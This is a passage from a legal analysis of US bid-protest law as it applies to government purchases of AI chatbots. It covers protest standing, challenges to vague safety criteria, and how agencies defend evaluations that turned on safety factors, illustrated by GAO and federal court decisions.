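A bidder's right to protest the benefits chatbot purchase depends on which contract the agency uses. A losing bidder for an $8 million order can protest at GAO or in court if the agency buys through the Schedule, but cannot protest the safety rating at all if the agency uses another civilian contract with several holders, even if the evaluators and the wording are identical. GSA's proposal would remove this difference by barring protests of all but the largest Schedule orders. PilieroMazza's *Loser Pays*, a law firm's analysis of the proposal, calls this change a "significant departure" from well-established precedent. The change would also affect the same contracts to which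 GSA has been adding its AI clause.

### Clauses added to existing contracts

GSA planned to add the AI clause to Schedule contracts through a mass modification, in which it sends every affected vendor the same amendment to sign. A protest is unlikely to help a vendor that objects to the wording, because GSA is not running a competition and GAO would ordinarily treat the dispute as contract administration.

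The vendor can ask GSA for an exception or refuse to sign. Refusing is risky because Schedule contracts have normally let either side cancel on 30 days' notice, and a vendor without one loses access to all the agencies that order through the Schedule. If the vendor signs, it can still bring a contract claim later over the meaning of "reasonable efforts" or "objectivity", but it will have a harder time arguing that the clause should never have applied.

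A company applying for its first Schedule contract is in a better position, at least in principle, because a prospective bidder can protest the solicitation's terms before submitting an offer. An existing vendor may get a similar chance when an agency seeks offers for a particular order and includes its own AI terms. But that protest would concern only the order and would leave the amended Schedule contract in place.

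### Developers that sell through another company

Many AI developers sell to the government through an integrator, a company that wins the main contract and combines other firms' products into one system. In August 2025 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, decided whether a developer can protest when its product is left out of an integrator's contract.

In 2020, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency asked for bids on SAFFIRE. The system was to include a repository to store and control access to visual intelligence, and computer vision, a type of AI that extracts information from images. Percipient.ai sold a commercial computer-vision platform but did not bid because it could not supply the repository. It did not claim to have looked for a partner to bid with. CACI, an integrator, won the contract in January 2021. The contract required CACI to use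 commercial products as far as practicable.

Percipient then asked the agency to evaluate its platform, and the agency referred Percipient to CACI. After a demonstration and much correspondence, CACI stopped following up. The agency later borrowed the platform for testing, but Percipient alleged that the agency tested the wrong function. In January 2023 Percipient protested, relying on a statute that requires defence agencies to prefer commercial products where practicable.

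The trial court dismissed *percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States* because of the restrictions on task-order protests. A three-judge Federal Circuit panel reversed in 2024, but the full court vacated the panel's ruling and reheard the question of standing. In 2025, it held seven to four that only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the award can protest, whatever type of violation it alleges. Percipient lost because it had not bid. The majority did not address the task-order restrictions, which might have blocked the case anyway.

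The same rule applies to a developer that objects to safety wording, although Percipient's complaint was about something else. Suppose an integrator offers the benefits agency a chatbot built on another company's model, and the evaluators mark the offer down because they find the model insufficiently "trustworthy". The developer may have the strongest evidence that the evaluators were wrong, and its reputation is at stake. But only the integrator can protest, and it may prefer to switch to another model or stay on good terms with the agency.

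A developer that wants to keep the right to protest can bid for the whole contract itself or join a venture that bids. Being a subcontractor is not enough, because the integrator remains the bidder. Developers may also want the integrator to promise to protest on request, or at least to pass on the agency's questions about the model. An integrator with other business at the same agency might not agree to protest on request.

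### The cost of protesting

Protesting may soon become riskier for companies that can do it. During GAO's automatic pause, the company already doing the work (the incumbent) may continue under a temporary extension or "bridge" contract. Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a suspicion in the market that some incumbents protest mainly for this extra time and revenue.

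Section 875 of the 2026 defence authorization act directs the Pentagon to write procedures for withholding up to 5% of an incumbent's payments while its protest is pending. Harrison (2026) explains in *Section 875 of the FY2026 NDAA* that the incumbent loses the money for good only if GAO, in a final decision, dismisses the protest because it had no reasonable basis in law or fact. Harrison adds that the rule covers only GAO protests and payments under a related bridge contract or extension. An incumbent earning $1 million a month over a 100-day protest would have about $165,000 at risk.

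The name "loser pays" is therefore misleading. An incumbent keeps its money if GAO considers its protest and denies it on the merits, and the Pentagon has nothing to withhold from a challenger that never held the contract. Congress's 180-day deadline for the procedures passed in June 2026. The Pentagon had still not proposed a rule when GSA asked Congress in July to create a similar one for civilian agencies, according to PilieroMazza.

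There is little evidence that protests needed discouraging. GAO told Congress that existing procedures were enough to limit the harm from baseless protests, so it did not endorse making losing protesters pay, though it outlined withholding an incumbent's profit or fee as an option. Venable (2025) quotes GAO's finding that protests against the Pentagon had fallen 48% in ten years. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth nonetheless backed the power to withhold or recoup an incumbent's profit or fee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contract Protest Overhaul Pushed Even as Challenges Drop*.

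PilieroMazza asks whether a protest dismissed only because it was late would trigger forfeiture, and the Pentagon has yet to settle this. Much depends on the answer in disputes over vague AI criteria. GAO dismissed ARiA's protest partly because it was late and partly because it failed to state a valid basis. ARiA was not an incumbent, but an incumbent that made the same mistakes could lose money for failing to state a valid basis, whatever the Pentagon decides about lateness. It could avoid the penalty by going straight to the Court of Federal Claims, if the court can hear a protest of that purchase, but it would give up the automatic pause.

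## Can a bidder strike out a vague safety criterion before offers are due?

A company with the right to protest can challenge a solicitation's wording while it is still preparing its offer, but GAO tolerates very loose wording as long as bidders can tell what to write about. Bidders have had more success showing that two parts of a solicitation contradict each other, or that a requirement is stricter than the agency needs.

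### How much detail an agency owes bidders

An agency must give bidders enough detail "to compete intelligently and on a relatively equal basis", as GAO put it in *Federal Acquisition Services Team OASIS JV*, but it need not remove every uncertainty. The protester in that case wanted a contract to support budgeting and purchasing at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It challenged CISA's evaluation criteria almost phrase by phrase, and GAO rejected every objection.

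| CISA's wording | FAST's objection | GAO's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "at the tactical level" | Nonsensical, and not a term of art | Imprecise, but bidders could tell that they should describe purchases they had helped an agency make |
| "ability to support" | Could mean capability or a record of success | In context, CISA was reviewing records of performance |
| "ability to independently develop and define" | No indication of how CISA would judge success | Bidders knew the basis of the evaluation, so CISA did not owe them a measuring standard |
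| "transcend beyond [the] status quo" | Nonsensical | Intelligible, because CISA went on to explain it as going beyond routine methods |
| "tools" | Could mean software, which CISA would supply itself | CISA paired the word with "processes", so it meant ways of working |
| "existing business processes" | CISA had not described its current processes | Bidders knew that CISA would rate how well they could improve its purchasing |
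| "quality of subcontractor" | No objective measure | The instructions asked how bidders choose subcontractors, so CISA would rate that |
| "strong business processes" | No definition of "strong" | The instructions asked how bidders keep customers satisfied, and CISA would rate the quality of the answer |

(GAO also quotes the last phrase as "strong business practices", though CISA wrote "processes".)

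GAO repeatedly found the meaning of a criterion in its context, usually the instructions on what to submit. Once bidders knew the topic, GAO saw no duty for CISA to "spoon feed" them what a good answer looked like. It conceded that a definition of "traditional" purchasing tools might have helped. But it expected bidders to use their own expertise, and thought a company in FAST's line of work "well-equipped to determine what constitutes an innovative procurement technique". Seventeen vendors had submitted quotations, and none had asked what a traditional tool was. One of FAST's members held the existing contract, so GAO did not see how the missing definition could have hurt FAST.

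A travel company also lost its challenge in GAO's *CW Government Travel, Inc. d/b/a CWTSato Travel* (2022). After the Court of Federal Claims blocked GSA's award of an Army travel contract to a rival, GSA cancelled the competition and started again with shorter criteria. The old "corporate experience" criterion required bidders to show work of similar scope and size, an ability to hire and keep qualified staff, and expertise in particular services. The new one required only experience and knowledge of the travel management industry. CW Government Travel called this nonsensical because only travel companies could bid. GAO denied the challenge because GSA had moved much of the detail into the submission instructions.

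After the company filed its protest, GSA did agree to revise the requirements for key staff, define which past projects counted as relevant, and say more about a new booking system. GAO then dismissed those complaints as moot. An AI vendor that wants to know what an agency means by "safe" may likewise be more likely to get a clarification than a ruling.

### When a solicitation contradicts itself

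The Army Corps of Engineers lost a protest of this type in GAO's *IDS International Government Services, LLC* (2020), over a contract to maintain facilities in Afghanistan. For its "experience" factor, the Corps asked bidders to list three to six past projects and said it would rate the depth of their experience. But its table of ratings defined an "outstanding" proposal as one with "an exceptional approach and understanding of the requirements", which describes a bidder's plans rather than its past work.

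The Corps replied that evaluators would infer a bidder's understanding from its experience, but GAO said this did not account for the word "approach". The Corps also argued that adjectival ratings are only guides to a decision. GAO agreed, but said this principle applies to disputes over awards and does not help a bidder that cannot tell what to put in its proposal. The contracting officer had copied the ratings from a Defense Department guide and apparently picked the wrong set.

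In the same decision, GAO excused two omissions. The Corps had not stated the relative weights of its non-price factors, but under GAO's precedents, factors without stated weights count equally. The Corps also had not defined "scheduled" and "unscheduled" operations and maintenance, but bidders could work out the difference from related definitions. GAO can fill a gap with a default rule or with context, but it can't resolve a contradiction that way, because any reading it chose would leave some of the agency's words without effect.

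An agency buying AI could easily repeat the Corps's mistake by copying stock ratings. Suppose the benefits agency names its factor "demonstrated safety of the chatbot", asks for test results, and then adopts a table that rewards an exceptional "approach". A bidder with excellent results that said little about its methods could not tell how it would be rated. The Energy Department's wording is open to a similar attack because it is unclear about who writes the test suites, and a bidder cannot price the tests without knowing that. The invented factor "approach to safe and responsible AI", by contrast, fits the stock ratings, though it reveals little about safety.

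IDS, which already held the Afghan contract, also complained that its rivals lacked the information to price the work properly. GAO held that a company cannot make that complaint on its competitors' behalf. A developer that has run an agency's pilot chatbot would have the same problem if it argued that outsiders could not tell what "safe" means.

### The deadline for objecting

GAO's regulations require a bidder to raise a patent ambiguity before offers are due, and the Federal Circuit set an equivalent rule for the courts in *Blue & Gold Fleet, L.P. v. United States* (2007). In that case, the company that ran the ferries to Alcatraz lost the contract to Hornblower by 21.5 points to 26.5. It then argued that the National Park Service should not have rated Hornblower's offer as financially viable, because the offer left out wages and benefits that a federal labour law required.

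Blue & Gold presented this as a complaint about the evaluation, but the court treated it as a complaint about the solicitation because the Park Service had never told bidders to follow that law. Blue & Gold had known this from the start, so it had waived the point. Without this waiver rule, the court reasoned, a bidder could notice a defect, stay silent, and raise it only if it lost, restarting the competition knowing more about its rivals' offers.

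Courts could recast losing bidders' complaints in AI competitions in the same way. A bidder might argue after award that the agency should not have rated the winner's chatbot "safe" without a bias test. If the agency never asked for one, the court may well treat the argument as a complaint about the solicitation that comes too late.

In a long dissent in June 2020, Judge Reyna questioned whether the waiver rule was still sound, according to *Federal Circuit Panel Split Over Application and Survival of Blue and Gold*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Federal Circuit has kept applying the rule. Justia's summary of *M.R. Pittman Group, LLC v. United States* (2023) notes that waiver does not remove the trial court's power to hear a case, but the protester in that case still lost.

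The most recent example is *Utech, Inc. v. United States* (2026), a nonprecedential Federal Circuit decision from June. The Department of Veterans Affairs wanted software for endoscopy records. It based its estimated quantities on 24 sites a year, but it also called the contract "VA-wide" and attached a list of 148 facilities. More than a year after the deadline, Utech, which had not bid in its own name, protested that the contract covered only 24 sites. The court held that any ambiguity was patent, citing as evidence the questions other companies had asked about the number of sites.

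Together with FAST's case, this means a bidder can be hurt whether or not companies ask the agency what "trustworthy" means. GAO may treat silence as evidence that everyone understood the term, while a court may treat questions from several companies as evidence that the problem was obvious and that a late protester should have raised it sooner.

The Federal Circuit noted that it has also extended the waiver rule to changes an agency makes to a solicitation after offers are in but before it picks a winner, if the bidder had a chance to object before award. A company that had already bid when an agency added the GSA AI clause would have to object promptly, before the agency picks a winner.

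A bidder can protect itself by filing a protest with the agency instead of going to GAO or to court. IDS first protested to the Corps, the day before proposals were due. *Blue and Gold Safe For Now*, another Wiley alert, reports that Harmonia did much the same with Customs and Border Protection, and that the Federal Circuit held that this preserved its objection for a later lawsuit. Asking about the criterion during the ordinary question period is less confrontational, but it probably does not preserve the objection if the agency's answer is unhelpful.

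### Ambiguities that surface later

A bidder can still win a protest after the deadline if the ambiguity was latent. In GAO's *Perimeter Security Partners, LLC* (2025), the Army Corps limited part of each quotation to 15 pages but did not count "Resumes, Schedules, Table of Contents, Cover Page/Letter, Cut Sheets, Drawings etc." Perimeter put an organizational chart and a chart of response times in appendices. The first panel read both charts and rated the quotation "good". Perimeter lost and protested, and the Corps agreed to have a new panel evaluate again. That panel decided that the charts were not drawings and so counted toward the limit. It removed them, then rated the quotation "unacceptable" because they were missing. Perimeter's price was about $1.4 million lower than the winner's.

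GAO consulted dictionaries and found both readings of "Drawings etc." reasonable. It judged the ambiguity latent because the wording contained no "obvious, gross, or glaring" error and no two provisions conflicted irreconcilably. Two panels had also read the same words differently, which strengthened that view. GAO recommended that the Corps either clarify the rule and take new quotations, or restore the charts and evaluate again.

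Such a protester has ten days to file from when it knew or should have known of the problem. In GAO's *Patriot Group International, Inc* (2024), a company argued that the Air Force had no consistent idea of what counted as a good "approach". GAO dismissed the argument as late because the company raised it only in a supplemental protest, though its first protest had cited the same pages of the Air Force's decision.

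The Perimeter route would be difficult to use for the benefits agency's "free of harmful bias," even though equal accuracy and an absence of demeaning language are both reasonable readings. Companies and civil liberties groups have complained publicly and in detail that federal AI terms are unclear, and an agency can cite those complaints to show that any competent vendor would have anticipated the ambiguity. That makes "bias" close to the opposite of "drawings etc.," a routine phrase that nobody had reason to question.

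A late protester that relies on "safe" alone is worse off still, because the word doesn't supply even one definite reading, let alone two.

### Requirements that shut out too many bidders

A bidder can also protest that a requirement is unduly restrictive, meaning that it restricts competition more than the agency's needs justify. The agency must then show that the requirement is "reasonably necessary to meet the agency's needs", according to LexBlog. Its reasons must also "withstand logical scrutiny", in GAO's words as quoted in SmallGovCon's *GAO Finds CIO-SP4 Unduly Restrictive; Recommends Amendment*. In the CIO-SP4 protest, GAO faulted a limit on the experience that some joint ventures could claim under a self-scoring system, so bidders can challenge scoring rules as well as minimum requirements.

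Certificates are the closest equivalent to a third-party safety requirement for AI. Immigration and Customs Enforcement once required bidders to hold level 3 certification in capability maturity model integration (CMMI), which grades how well a company manages its development work. Insight Technology Solutions protested. GAO accepted that the agency could require the certificate, but not that bidders had to submit it with their proposals. The agency said it needed early proof to evaluate bidders. According to JD Supra's *Insight Technology Solutions, Inc*, GAO found nothing in the record to show a need for certification before work began, and recommended letting bidders produce the certificate at award.

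Requiring a certificate early is not always excessive. In *KPaul Properties, LLC* (2021), another part of the same department required an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) certificate with the first-phase proposal, and GAO upheld the requirement because it was reasonably related to the agency's needs.

The difficulty of getting a certificate also matters little. Omnicell could not find an agency to sponsor its application for a security certification that the Army required for cabinets, so it objected to the requirement. The Army showed that the cabinets had to connect to the Defense Department's computer system and could not do so without the certification. GAO accepted this, and Omnicell also lost the right to contest the other terms because it could not meet this one (summarized by PubKGroup). By contrast, PubKGroup reports that GAO struck down a Marine Corps requirement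 that the main contractor be an independent public accountant. That requirement rested on little more than the agency's unsubstantiated belief that such firms do good work.

Suppose the benefits agency asks for an independent laboratory's certificate that the chatbot is "safe". The agency clearly needs a chatbot that gives claimants correct advice, but it must connect the certificate to that need. If the laboratory mainly tests whether a model will help someone build a weapon, its certificate shows very little about advice on benefits. If the agency relied instead on a general belief that certified developers are more careful, it would be close to the Marine Corps's position.

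The benefits agency should also consider other ways to get the same assurance, such as running its own set of claimants' questions through each chatbot. Jackson Kelly's *An Old-Fashioned Protest Ground--Unduly Restrictive Requirements--Still Alive and Well* describes a purchase in which an agency insisted on equipment that operators could load while it was running. A bidder pointed out that two large sheet feeders would keep production going just as well. GAO sustained the protest because the agency had not considered such alternatives. Unless the benefits agency can explain why it needs the certificate at the outset, it should accept one at award.

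This gives agencies an unfortunate incentive to leave safety criteria vague. An official who replaces "safe" with a named certificate or a minimum score makes the requirement clearer but must be ready to justify it. Leaving the word alone exposes the agency only to a vagueness challenge, in which the bidder has the harder case to make.

### "Safe", "trustworthy" and "ideologically neutral"

As a rated factor, "safe" would probably survive if the agency also tells bidders what to describe, such as testing, staffing and past incidents. CISA's instructions clarified "strong" in the same way. The bare specification "shall be safe" is more exposed. In the IDS decision, GAO said that an agency's description of its needs must be free from ambiguity and state its minimum needs accurately. A bidder can't work out from "shall be safe" how much testing to pay for. The agency would answer that it may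 write a contract with "maximum risks on the contractor and minimum burdens on the agency", a principle from the same decision, and that bidders can raise their prices to cover the risk. That answer works better for a risk that bidders can estimate, such as the cost of fuel, than for one whose size depends on what the agency later decides "safe" means.

"Trustworthy" is broader, and an agency might use it to cover accuracy, privacy, cybersecurity or all three. GAO would probably treat it as a heading for whatever the instructions list. If they list nothing, a bidder can argue that, unlike the bidders in FAST's competition, it does not even know what topic to address.

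Agencies have defined "ideologically neutral" more fully than the other terms, although it sounds the most contentious. GAO would likely read the phrase together with the definitions in the executive order and the Energy Department's clause, as it read "transcend beyond the status quo" together with CISA's explanation. A protester would do better to argue that the solicitation contradicts itself than that the phrase is vague. The most obvious conflict is between neutrality and truthfulness, as in the example of the Earth's age. But GAO tries to read a solicitation so that every provision has some effect, and it could reconcile the two by applying neutrality only to matters of opinion.

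### Expertise in a trade that disagrees

GAO's reliance on expertise in FAST's case assumes that a competent bidder can work out what the agency wants. That is plausible for procurement consultants, who have presumably all seen routine purchasing and can recognize a departure from it. AI developers are experts too, but they disagree about what makes a system safe or unbiased.

The agency's best argument is that GAO never required agreement on what a term means. It did not ask whether procurement consultants share a definition of "innovative", and they probably do not. An agency that rates bidders' approaches wants to see how each company understands the problem, so different answers are part of what it compares. AI developers also use words like "safe" and "responsible" in their own policies and publicity, which weakens a claim that they cannot tell what those words mean.

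The bidder's best argument relies on the other half of GAO's test, that bidders can compete on a "relatively equal basis". Expertise helps them do that only if it leads them to interpret the criterion in roughly the same way. Two excellent developers could read "free of harmful bias", apply their best professional judgment, and price two different products. More expertise would not resolve the difference, since each would only get better at defending its own reading. The bidder can also point to evidence that FAST lacked. CISA received no questions from 17 vendors, while GSA received many comments on its draft AI clause, several of them asking for clearer terms.

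GAO would probably side with the agency on a rated factor, where a bidder that reads the criterion in an unexpected way loses some credit but is not excluded. The bidder's argument is much stronger against a pass-or-fail requirement, because a reasonable expert who guesses wrong is excluded from the competition. To win, the bidder should file before the deadline and set out two readings of the requirement, with the design and price that would follow from each. FAST objected to the wording but never showed GAO how it would have led to two different proposals.

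## Can an award that turned on a vague safety factor be defended?

An agency can usually defend such an award if its evaluators recorded why they thought one offer safer than another. By the time of the award, a losing bidder has normally missed the deadline for objecting to the safety factor's wording, so it has to challenge how the evaluators applied the factor.

Suppose the competition for the benefits chatbot comes down to two companies. Bidder A asks for $9.0 million and Bidder B for $7.6 million. Under "approach to safe and responsible AI", the evaluators give A a strength because it has published a safety framework, a document in which a developer describes the risks it tests for and how it will respond to them. They give B a weakness because it does not use outside red-teaming, in which independent specialists deliberately try to make a system misbehave. B has published a safety framework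 too, but the evaluators do not mention it. The agency decides that A's approach to safety is worth the extra $1.4 million, and B protests. (The agency is buying through GSA's Schedule, so the order is not too small to protest.)

No published GAO or court decision appears to have depended on an evaluation factor about AI safety, ethics or governance, so any prediction about B's protest has to rely on analogy, mostly with disputes over staffing, training and past experience.

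### The nearest AI decision

The closest case is the Court of Federal Claims' *Scale Ai, Inc. v. United States* (2026), about a contract to label overhead imagery for training AI models. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency asked each bidder to describe its own performance standards, measurement methods and thresholds. Scale AI, which held the previous contract, promised that finished labels would be 90% accurate but allowed first attempts to be only 70–75% accurate. The evaluators doubted that later checks could fix so many errors, so they assigned a deficiency, which made the proposal ineligible.

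Scale answered that the lower figure applied only to trainees, but the judge found the same figure in Scale's description of its production work. Scale also objected that the agency had rated Scale's quality control "outstanding" after an oral presentation. The judge compared the presentation to a film trailer and the written proposal to the film, and saw nothing irrational in the agency liking only the trailer.

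Scale argued that the agency had applied an unstated evaluation criterion by assessing quality control under a heading about performance metrics. It withdrew the argument at the hearing, but the judge explained that it would have failed anyway because Scale had filled that part of its own proposal with discussion of quality control.

Accuracy is easier to measure than safety, so the comparison with B is imperfect. But the agency's definition of a deficiency was also vague, since it included any combination of weaknesses that raised the risk of failure to "an unacceptable level". The agency won because its evaluators could point to two conflicting numbers in the proposal and explain why the conflict worried them.

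Two other recent protests concerned agencies' alleged use of AI to evaluate bids, not the safety of what the agencies were buying. Trax International sued in July 2026 over an Army contract worth about $450 million. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026), Trax alleges that an AI tool made up references to its proposal, and that the Army's records do not show whether a person or a tool assigned the winner's strengths. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* (2026) reports that an earlier protester, Salient CRGT, made a similar claim at GAO and then abandoned it, apparently for lack of information.

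### What an agency has to show

An agency must follow its announced factors, record its reasons, and treat similar features of different offers alike. Its judgment must be reasonable, but it can be subjective.

The courts apply a similar test. In the Federal Circuit's *Banknote Corporation of America, Inc. v. United States* (2004), the stamp printer Guilford Gravure had lost a Postal Service competition. The contracting officer told bidders at a debriefing that choosing the best value was a subjective judgment with no specific formula. The court upheld the choice, asking whether the agency had given "a coherent and reasonable explanation of its exercise of discretion" and putting a "heavy burden" on the protester to show that it had not. Judges have since adopted a procedure that resembles a trial on the written record, but the Scale AI decision applies the same rational-basis test.

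Guilford also argued that the Postal Service had a hidden criterion: it wanted winners whose printing methods complemented one another. Guilford inferred this from the contracting officer's description of one of the three winners as a "solid fit" with the other two. The Federal Circuit did not think the phrase supported that inference. PubKGroup reports that in a later case, a losing bidder complained that the Army had praised the winner's approach as "collaborative" and "distinctive", and the court dismissed these as passing remarks that had little effect on the decision. If the benefits agency's award memo called A "more trustworthy" only in passing, that would give B little basis for a protest.

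### When a factor covers something it does not mention

GAO allows evaluators to weigh a consideration the solicitation does not list if the stated factors reasonably and logically encompass it. There must be "a clear nexus" between the consideration and those factors.

When GSA sought IT services for the housing department, it asked vendors how they would meet performance measures and warned them not to send generic quality-control processes. It found a deficiency in Lamb Informatics' quotation because Lamb had not explained how it would measure performance. Lamb protested that GSA had not asked for this, and lost. According to PubKGroup, GAO held that evaluators judging whether a plan was effective could consider how the vendor would measure its results. GAO also saw no reason to question GSA's description of Lamb's approach as "generic and aspirational", which would also fit many companies'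 statements about responsible AI.

Evaluators have even more discretion when they describe a concern as a risk. An agency may always consider risk intrinsic to a stated factor, as LaChance explains in *The Solicitation Didn't Say the Agency Would Assess Risk*, a summary of a protest over building maintenance. Evaluators can phrase almost any doubt about a chatbot's safety as a risk of poor performance.

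There are limits to how far an agency can defend such an award. In GAO's *DAS Federal, LLC* (2026), the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) wanted a company to run its training website for health-care inspectors. One evaluation factor was corporate experience, meaning similar work the vendor had already done. The evaluators marked DAS down under that factor because its quotation lacked "a formal risk matrix", scores for the probability and impact of each risk, and plans for reducing risks specific to this program. CMS pointed out that the winner would have to use industry best practices to manage risk, and argued that these typically include such documents.

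GAO sustained the protest because CMS had asked DAS to describe its past work, then penalized it for not proposing future work. CMS appealed to best practice only after DAS protested, and that argument did not match what the evaluators had written, so GAO gave it little weight.

The Navy made a similar error in GAO's *Solvere Technical Group, LLC* (2025). It told bidders to write "TBD" (to be determined) for any junior position they had not yet filled, and gave staff six months to obtain a security certificate. Solvere followed both instructions. The evaluators still assigned it a significant weakness for having too many unfilled positions, because the people hired might arrive without certificates. The Navy then chose a rival that cost about $15.5 million more. GAO accepted that worrying about uncertified staff might be understandable on a secure network, but the Navy had not required early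 certification or warned bidders that relying on the six months would count against them.

In both cases the evaluators contradicted something fairly specific in their solicitation. A factor like "safe and responsible AI" gives them much less to contradict, so a protester may do better to challenge the evaluation itself.

### The missing support in the Amentum and SOSi protests

The Defense Intelligence Agency lost such a case in GAO's *Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC* (2026). The agency wanted intelligence analysts for US Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, under an order worth about $815 million. It recorded oral presentations from nine companies, each of which answered the same questions and worked through a test scenario.

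The agency had announced a single technical factor, which covered "proposed approach, similar expertise, and substantial understanding" of the work, among other things. The evaluators noted anything that raised or lowered their confidence in a company, then rated that confidence as high, some or low. The highest-rated company would win if its price was fair and reasonable, so the agency was not making a best-value tradeoff.

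| Company | Confidence | Findings that raised it | Findings that lowered it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics (GDIT), the winner | High | 3 | 0 | $814.9 million |
| SOS International (SOSi) | High | 4 | 1 | $806.6 million |
| Amentum | Some | 2 | 2 | $789.6 million |

The one finding against SOSi was that it had cited experience with an obsolete classified network, CENTRIXS, when answering a question about video systems. The evaluators believed SOSi meant a version used in Afghanistan, which the military had retired more than eight years earlier. SOSi denied mentioning the network in that answer.

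GAO listened to the recording and agreed with SOSi. The agency had not identified any words that could count as a reference to CENTRIXS. GDIT argued that it was enough that SOSi had named the network once, in reply to a different question. But the agency had not relied on that remark, and GAO doubted that it would have supported the criticism. The mistake mattered because the official who chose GDIT had emphasized that nothing in GDIT's presentation lowered confidence, and without the CENTRIXS finding, the same would have been true of SOSi's.

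Amentum, the incumbent contractor, objected to how the evaluators had treated "upskilling", or improving the abilities of the existing staff. All three findings in GDIT's favour mentioned upskilling in some form. Both findings against Amentum were for not mentioning it, one under training and the other under the plan for taking over the work. Amentum argued that upskilling was an unstated criterion and that the evaluators had counted it several times. GAO rejected both arguments. The agency had asked bidders about training, recruitment and the transition from the old contract, and upskilling was relevant to each.

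Amentum won on unequal treatment. It had in fact spoken about upskilling, roughly four minutes into the recording, and both companies had described comprehensive training programs. The agency argued that Amentum had to show that every element of its proposal was identical to GDIT's, but GAO did not require that. GAO looked for an explanation of why one program raised confidence and the other lowered it, and found that the evaluators had only repeated their conclusions. It could not tell whether the proposals differed or whether the agency had read Amentum's more strictly.

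GAO recommended that the agency reevaluate the proposals, document the new evaluation adequately, and terminate GDIT's order if another company came out ahead. It did not ask the agency to define "substantial understanding" or rewrite the factor.

### One-sentence criticisms

GAO reached a similar result in November 2025, in a protest by Castro & Company against the Federal Election Commission. (This is separate from the Castro case involving Guidehouse.) The commission wanted accounting support, and Castro offered the lowest of seven prices. The evaluators used a single sentence to assess a weakness, faulting Castro for omitting "specific details and timeline details", though the commission had not asked for timelines. They also found a deficiency because the quotation lacked "a structured response", although Castro's headings followed the order of the commission's task list.

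Castro argued that the evaluators' criticisms relied on unstated criteria. The commission replied that Castro was cherry-picking phrases and that its proposal generally lacked detail across at least 40 requirements, but it did not name one that Castro had failed to address. GAO sustained the protest mainly because it could not work out what the evaluators had meant. It also faulted the commission for leaving Castro out of the tradeoff without explanation and for failing to document how it had considered a possible conflict of interest.

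Judges also object when an agency doesn't give its reasons. In January 2026, the Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order because the Army had not explained its technical evaluation well enough for a court to review it (Perry, 2026, *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*).

An agency can keep a full record and still lose, as CMS did when it applied the wrong criterion. But none of these agencies lost because its factor was too broad. A broad factor still makes a thin record riskier, because a reviewer can't infer the reason for a score from the factor's wording if the evaluators' notes omit it.

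### Bidder B's three arguments

B would probably first argue that outside red-teaming was an unstated criterion. The benefits agency has the better case if it asked bidders to describe their testing, staff and handling of past incidents, because who carries out the tests is a natural part of that subject, much as upskilling was a natural part of training. B could cite the risk matrix that CMS had never requested, but the agency would answer that CMS was supposed to judge past experience, whereas this factor concerns a bidder's approach.

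Small changes to the solicitation would help B. If the agency had allowed bidders to test with their own staff, it would be penalizing B for using a permitted option, as the Navy did with Solvere. B would also benefit if the agency had promised strengths for outside testing but had not warned that the lack of it would count as a weakness. PubKGroup describes a protest by BITS in which the solicitation offered strengths for innovation. GAO accepted that the agency could withhold a strength from a bidder that offered no innovation, but not that it could assign that bidder a weakness.

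B's second argument, unequal treatment, is more promising. Both companies published a safety framework, but only A got credit for it. B must still show that the frameworks are alike in substance. If A's framework commits the company to withdrawing any version of the chatbot that gives too many wrong answers, and B's is a page of principles, the evaluators had good reason to treat them differently.

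B's lawyers should also check whether A used outside red-teaming. They can normally read A's proposal under a protective order, which keeps it from B's own staff. If A didn't use outside red-teaming either, and the evaluators didn't mark A down, B has a second, stronger example of unequal treatment. B should present these details as soon as it has them. GAO dismissed SOSi's initial claim of unequal treatment because SOSi gave no supporting facts.

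B's third argument, that the record is thin, depends on what the evaluators wrote. Suppose their entire note on B reads, "Lacks outside red-teaming, which raises safety concerns." That is little better than the Federal Election Commission's sentence about timelines, because it does not identify the concern or connect it to the chatbot. A defensible note would let an official see the evaluators' reasoning, even if the official disagreed with it. For example, it might read, "Bidder B's own engineers would do all the testing. They know how the chatbot is supposed to work, and may not try the confused or incomplete questions that claimants send."

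The agency can add some explanation after B protests. GAO will consider details that fill gaps in the original reasoning, if they are credible and consistent with it, but gives little weight to new judgments made in response to a protest. Explaining why outside testers find different faults would probably count as filling a gap. Comparing the two frameworks would be harder to justify as filling a gap, since the evaluators never mentioned B's.

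Even if the evaluators were right about both companies, the deciding official also has to explain why A's advantage is worth paying 18% more. Saying only that A is safer would not be enough. The official could say, for example, that wrong advice might cause claimants to miss appeal deadlines, and that A's testing is more likely to catch such mistakes.

### Could B have won?

If any of these arguments succeeds, B still has to show prejudice. Its lower price helps, because if the bidders were equal on everything but safety, removing B's weakness or giving it the same strength as A could leave the agency with no reason to pay $1.4 million more for A.

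B might show prejudice at GAO even if A led on other factors. GAO resolves doubts about prejudice in the protester's favour. DAS's rival was rated higher on all three non-price factors, and GAO found errors in the evaluation of only two. GAO still found prejudice, because DAS's price was about $3.2 million lower and a correct evaluation might have made the rival's higher price unjustifiable.

GAO can still deny a protest when the agency made a mistake, if the mistake didn't affect the award. According to Federal News Network, GAO acknowledged that the Army had wrongly assigned Trax a weakness, but called this a "harmless error" and denied the protest. B would face a similar problem if a third bidder had a better safety rating and bid only $7.2 million, because correcting B's score would probably not put B first.

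In court, B would have to prove more. The Scale AI decision repeats the Federal Circuit's rule that a court does not presume prejudice merely because an agency acted irrationally. In 2025, for example, National Energy Security Operations challenged the award of a contract to run the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The Court of Federal Claims agreed that the Energy Department had used unstated criteria, a finding that Pillsbury's *DOE's Misstep Didn't Matter* calls a rare win on the merits. The company still lost because, as Bloomberg Law's *Strategic Storage Keeps US Petroleum Reserve Management Award* (2025) reports, a better rating on that point would not have given it a substantial chance of winning the contract.

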